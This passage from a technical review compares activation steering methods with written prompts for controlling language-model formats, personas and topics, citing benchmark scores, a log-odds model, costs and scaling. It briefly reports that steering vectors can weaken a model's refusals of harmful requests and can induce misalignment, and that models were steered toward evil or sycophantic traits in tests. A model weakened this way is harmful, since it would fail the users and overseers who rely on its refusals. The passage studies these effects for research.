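In the same benchmark, Wu and colleagues tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. The difference in means had the highest average AUC, 0.942, where guessing would score 0.5. SAE features scored 0.695. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose a better feature for each concept, the SAE detection score rose to 0.917, but the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Choosing the features that best detect a concept therefore did not improve steering, which fits Xie's experience with JSON features.

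Wu and colleagues suspect that the labels are part of the problem, because automatic labelling tends to describe particular words instead of broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this with new labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features active on posts with a given tag and inactive on the rest. They dropped rare tags and features with little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches on each site. They also tuned the strength separately for each feature.

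With these labels, SAE steering on Gemma-2-9B scored about three times as high as the original SAE result, close to AxBench's LoRA score. Prompting also improved, because "baseball" is an easier instruction to follow than a typical Neuronpedia label, and it still scored higher than SAE steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that some SAE features steer well. It gives little evidence about steering toward a property chosen in advance, because they started from the features that matched best, whereas AxBench starts from a list of concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend feature steering for production and call it an exercise in "controlled damage".

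### Personality traits

Steering does best against prompting on personality. Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models toward being evil, sycophantic or prone to made-up facts, and compared trait scores out of 100 at the coherence that prompting achieves:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
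| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

All-layer PSR matched prompting on the Llama models and clearly outperformed it on Qwen. The difference in means, still the most common method in the literature, scored less than half as high as prompting on all three models. A paper that shows a plain steering vector works may therefore be describing a much weaker effect than one sentence in the prompt would have.

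### Why prompts and vectors can have similar effects

A constant vector at a single layer did not improve Phi-3's format accuracy by itself, but using one with the written instruction raised accuracy from 72.5% to 78.9%. Bigelow and colleagues proposed a belief model that offers an explanation.

They assume that a linear classifier could read from the activation h whether a concept is present, so that the log odds of the concept are w·h + c. Adding α·v to the activation changes this to

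w·(h + α·v) + c = (w·h + c) + α·(w·v)

The extra term is the same whatever the prompt, so steering shifts the starting log odds. Each example in the prompt adds a little less evidence than the one before, which gives:

log odds = b + a·α + γ·Nᵏ

where b is the starting log odds, α is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The researchers fit a, γ and k to the model's behaviour, with k between 0 and 1.

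Suppose b is −6, a and γ are 1, and k is 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 36 examples before the concept becomes more likely than not, because √36 cancels the −6. It needs 16 examples at steering strength 2, and only four at strength 4. Steering and examples can therefore substitute for each other. Bigelow and colleagues used this relationship to predict where the switch would happen in Llama-3.1-8B, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual switching points.

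A weak steering vector changes the probability of a behavior most when that probability is already near 50%. Raising the log odds by 1 takes a probability of 0.7% only to 1.8%, but takes 62% to 82%. If a written instruction has already brought the model close to complying, a vector that has little effect alone can make it comply in many of the remaining cases. This extrapolates from the work of Bigelow and colleagues, who varied the number of example answers in the prompt, not a written instruction.

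The theory was tested mostly on yes-or-no questions, and it has other limits. The equation fits average behaviour better than single answers, and the S-shaped pattern no longer holds beyond a certain steering strength. Steering had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini. The equation also has no term for an argument, such as a number of bullet points.

Steering a model toward compliance in general doesn't seem to be enough to make it follow formats, either. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) steered three models along a direction linked to following prompts about values, then tested them on IFEval. At strength 4, accuracy fell from 30% to 15% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 21% to 9% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but rose slightly on Qwen2.5-7B, from 28.5% to 29.2%. The paper concludes that steering along such a direction changes how a model expresses behaviour it already has, but can't make it better at meeting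 constraints.

### Predicting whether steering will work

Fan and colleagues generated 1.4 million steered answers to find out what makes steering succeed or fail. They tested 50 properties in each of three groups: surface properties such as emojis or capitals, discourse features such as asking a clarifying question or giving a warning, and personas or topics. Averaged over all the strengths they tried, steering with a difference in means succeeded in 9% to 12% of cases for surface properties, 21% to 30% for discourse features, and 20% to 27% for personas and topics, depending on the model.

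The kind of property therefore roughly predicts how well steering works, and it predicts poor results for output formats. However, Fan and colleagues built their vectors from sample answers, the source that worked worst in Ye and colleagues' comparison. Xie built a lowercase vector from instructions, and it worked 96% of the time. The low rates may reflect how the vectors were made as much as the properties they targeted.

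A more precise prediction is possible once the model has started to write. Fan and colleagues' SteerBoost works like this:

1. Generate the first six tokens with steering switched on.
2. Run the same tokens through the model again without steering.
3. Compare the two sets of activations at several layers, recording how far they have moved and how closely the movement lines up with the steering vector.
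4. Give these measurements to a classifier, a large set of small decision trees, which predicts whether the full answer will show too little of the property, succeed, or break down.

For difference-in-means vectors, the predictor's F1 score, averaged over the three outcomes, was about 0.8 on properties from its training data and 0.72 on new ones. It correctly classified 87% to 93% of the breakdowns but misclassified 20% to 37% of the successes as steering that was too weak.

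The first two tokens accounted for over 75% of the information that the classifier used. The direction in which the activations had moved was more informative than the distance. It is a good sign if the later layers still carry the edit in its original direction, but a large shift alone is not. This is a correlation, and Fan and colleagues did not test whether correcting the direction would fix a failing answer.

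An exhaustive search for a working steering strength tries all 45 strengths on each prompt and judges every finished answer. SteerBoost ranks the strengths by the first few tokens they produce and generates full answers only for the most promising. With up to 20 full attempts, it found a working strength in about 98% of the cases where the exhaustive search did, while generating 11% as many tokens. This still means many attempts at a single request, whereas a written instruction usually needs only one. The results also come from models with no more than 3 billion parameters.

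### Boosting attention to the instruction

If the prompt contains the right instruction and the model underweights it, the obvious remedy is to make the model attend to it more. Guardieiro and colleagues do this with a method called InstABoost, which needs no steering vector. In every layer, it multiplies the attention that each token pays to the instruction by a number M, then rescales all the attention weights so that they add up to 1 again. If the instruction had a share s of the attention, it now has

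s′ = M·s / (M·s + 1 − s)

If the share is 10% and M = 10, the new share is 1/1.9, or about 53%. Multiplying the weights by M is the same as adding log M to the raw attention scores before the model turns them into weights, which is how *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes the method.

Guardieiro and colleagues compared boosted attention with prompting and with six kinds of steering vector on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The tasks included writing with a given emotion, taking on a persona and avoiding toxic language. On tasks where prompting already beat steering vectors, such as anger and wealth-seeking, boosted attention averaged 93% accuracy, compared with 90% for the prompt alone and 40% for the best vector. On tasks where prompts and vectors were about equally good and either could improve on the plain model, boosting beat the next-best method by 8.5% on average. A vector did better than boosting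 at steering toward joy.

Vectors can probably do better than 40%. The researchers tried only strengths from 0.1 to 1 and layers 13 to 18, whereas Bigelow and colleagues got orderly effects at strengths up to 3 on a very similar model. One of the six vectors was also a random control. The comparison between 93% and 90% is more trustworthy because both methods used the same instruction, but the gain is modest.

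Unlike steering vectors, boosting requires the software to know which tokens are the instruction. That is easy when a company puts its formatting rules in a separate block, and harder when a user mixes the task and the formatting rules in one sentence, such as "tell me about Messi, in JSON, and keep it short". For their own attention method, Kang and Kim had a model rewrite the IFEval prompts so that the task came first and a list of instructions followed. The rewriting alone lowered the unsteered model's accuracy slightly, from 78.3% to 77.5%.

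Attention boosting and PSR both improve on a plain prompt, but it is still unclear which helps more. None of Guardieiro and colleagues' tasks involved an output format, and no published study seems to have compared the two methods on the same format test.

### Cost, data and access

The approaches also differ in what they need before they can run:

| Approach | Examples | Preparation | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
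| Prompt | None | Write the instruction | Text input |
| Attention boosting | Some, to choose M | Mark the instruction's tokens | Attention weights |
| Difference in means | 20 to about 450 pairs | One run per text, then a search for layer and strength | Activations |
| SAE feature | Some, to choose a feature | An SAE for that model and layer | Activations |
| PSR | 20 to 1,000 prompted answers | Gradient training, and a judge or program to filter the answers | Activations and gradients |

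Wu and colleagues used 144 examples per concept at less than $0.00006 each, so the data for one concept cost under a cent. Training an SAE costs far more, though someone else has often already done it. Searching for a layer and a strength can easily take more work than making the vector, and it has to be repeated for every new model because a vector from one model generally doesn't work in another.

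Edits and prompts differ little in efficiency. An edit adds a few operations per token, while a prompt takes up space in the model's input. Replacing a short prompt like "Format the output as JSON" with a vector saves almost nothing. Replacing a page of style rules would save more, if a vector could capture them.

The main practical obstacle is access to the model. Commercial APIs generally allow only one method in the table, prompting. Some also offer constrained decoding, which is more reliable for JSON syntax.

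On a company's own servers, the serving software makes steering difficult. Ordinary vLLM doesn't let users read or change activations, because it gains much of its speed by fixing the sequence of GPU operations in advance. Version 1 of the *vLLM Hook* plug-in, from November 2026, builds the change to the activations into that fixed sequence, so steering slows generation only a little. It also works with vLLM's standard server, and one of its demonstrations follows Stolfo and colleagues' method. The plug-in only applies vectors, so the user still has to find one that works. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that two open-source steering libraries, llm-steer and steering-vectors, don't yet handle models so large that their layers must be split across several GPUs.

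*Steering Externalities* (2026) found that steering vectors built for harmless purposes, including formatting, can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. But *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that developers can reduce this effect and keep most of the benefit of steering.

### Larger models

Nearly all the evidence comparing steering with prompting comes from open models of about 2 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the models most people use. This includes the finding that Gurgurov and colleagues' jointly trained gates beat prompting on pairs of properties.

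Researchers steered larger models in 2026, mostly for other purposes. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) added difference-in-means vectors at a few neighbouring layers in models of up to 32 billion parameters. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used the same kind of vector at layer 40 of a frontier model, halfway through the network. The technique therefore carries over to larger models, but neither paper tests whether it can enforce a format. The closest evidence comes from Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, who steered output language and conciseness in models of up to 70 billion parameters and found that a written prompt generally did better than the two vectors together.

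Steering may offer less benefit over prompting as models get larger. Between the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models, prompting gained 19 points on the IFEval formats and single-layer PSR gained 11. The benefit of adding PSR to the prompt shrank from 16 points to 7, and all-layer PSR's lead over prompting on AxBench shrank from 0.14 to 0.05. Two sizes of one model family are weak evidence for a trend, but if it holds, the largest models will follow written format instructions so reliably that a steering vector would add little.
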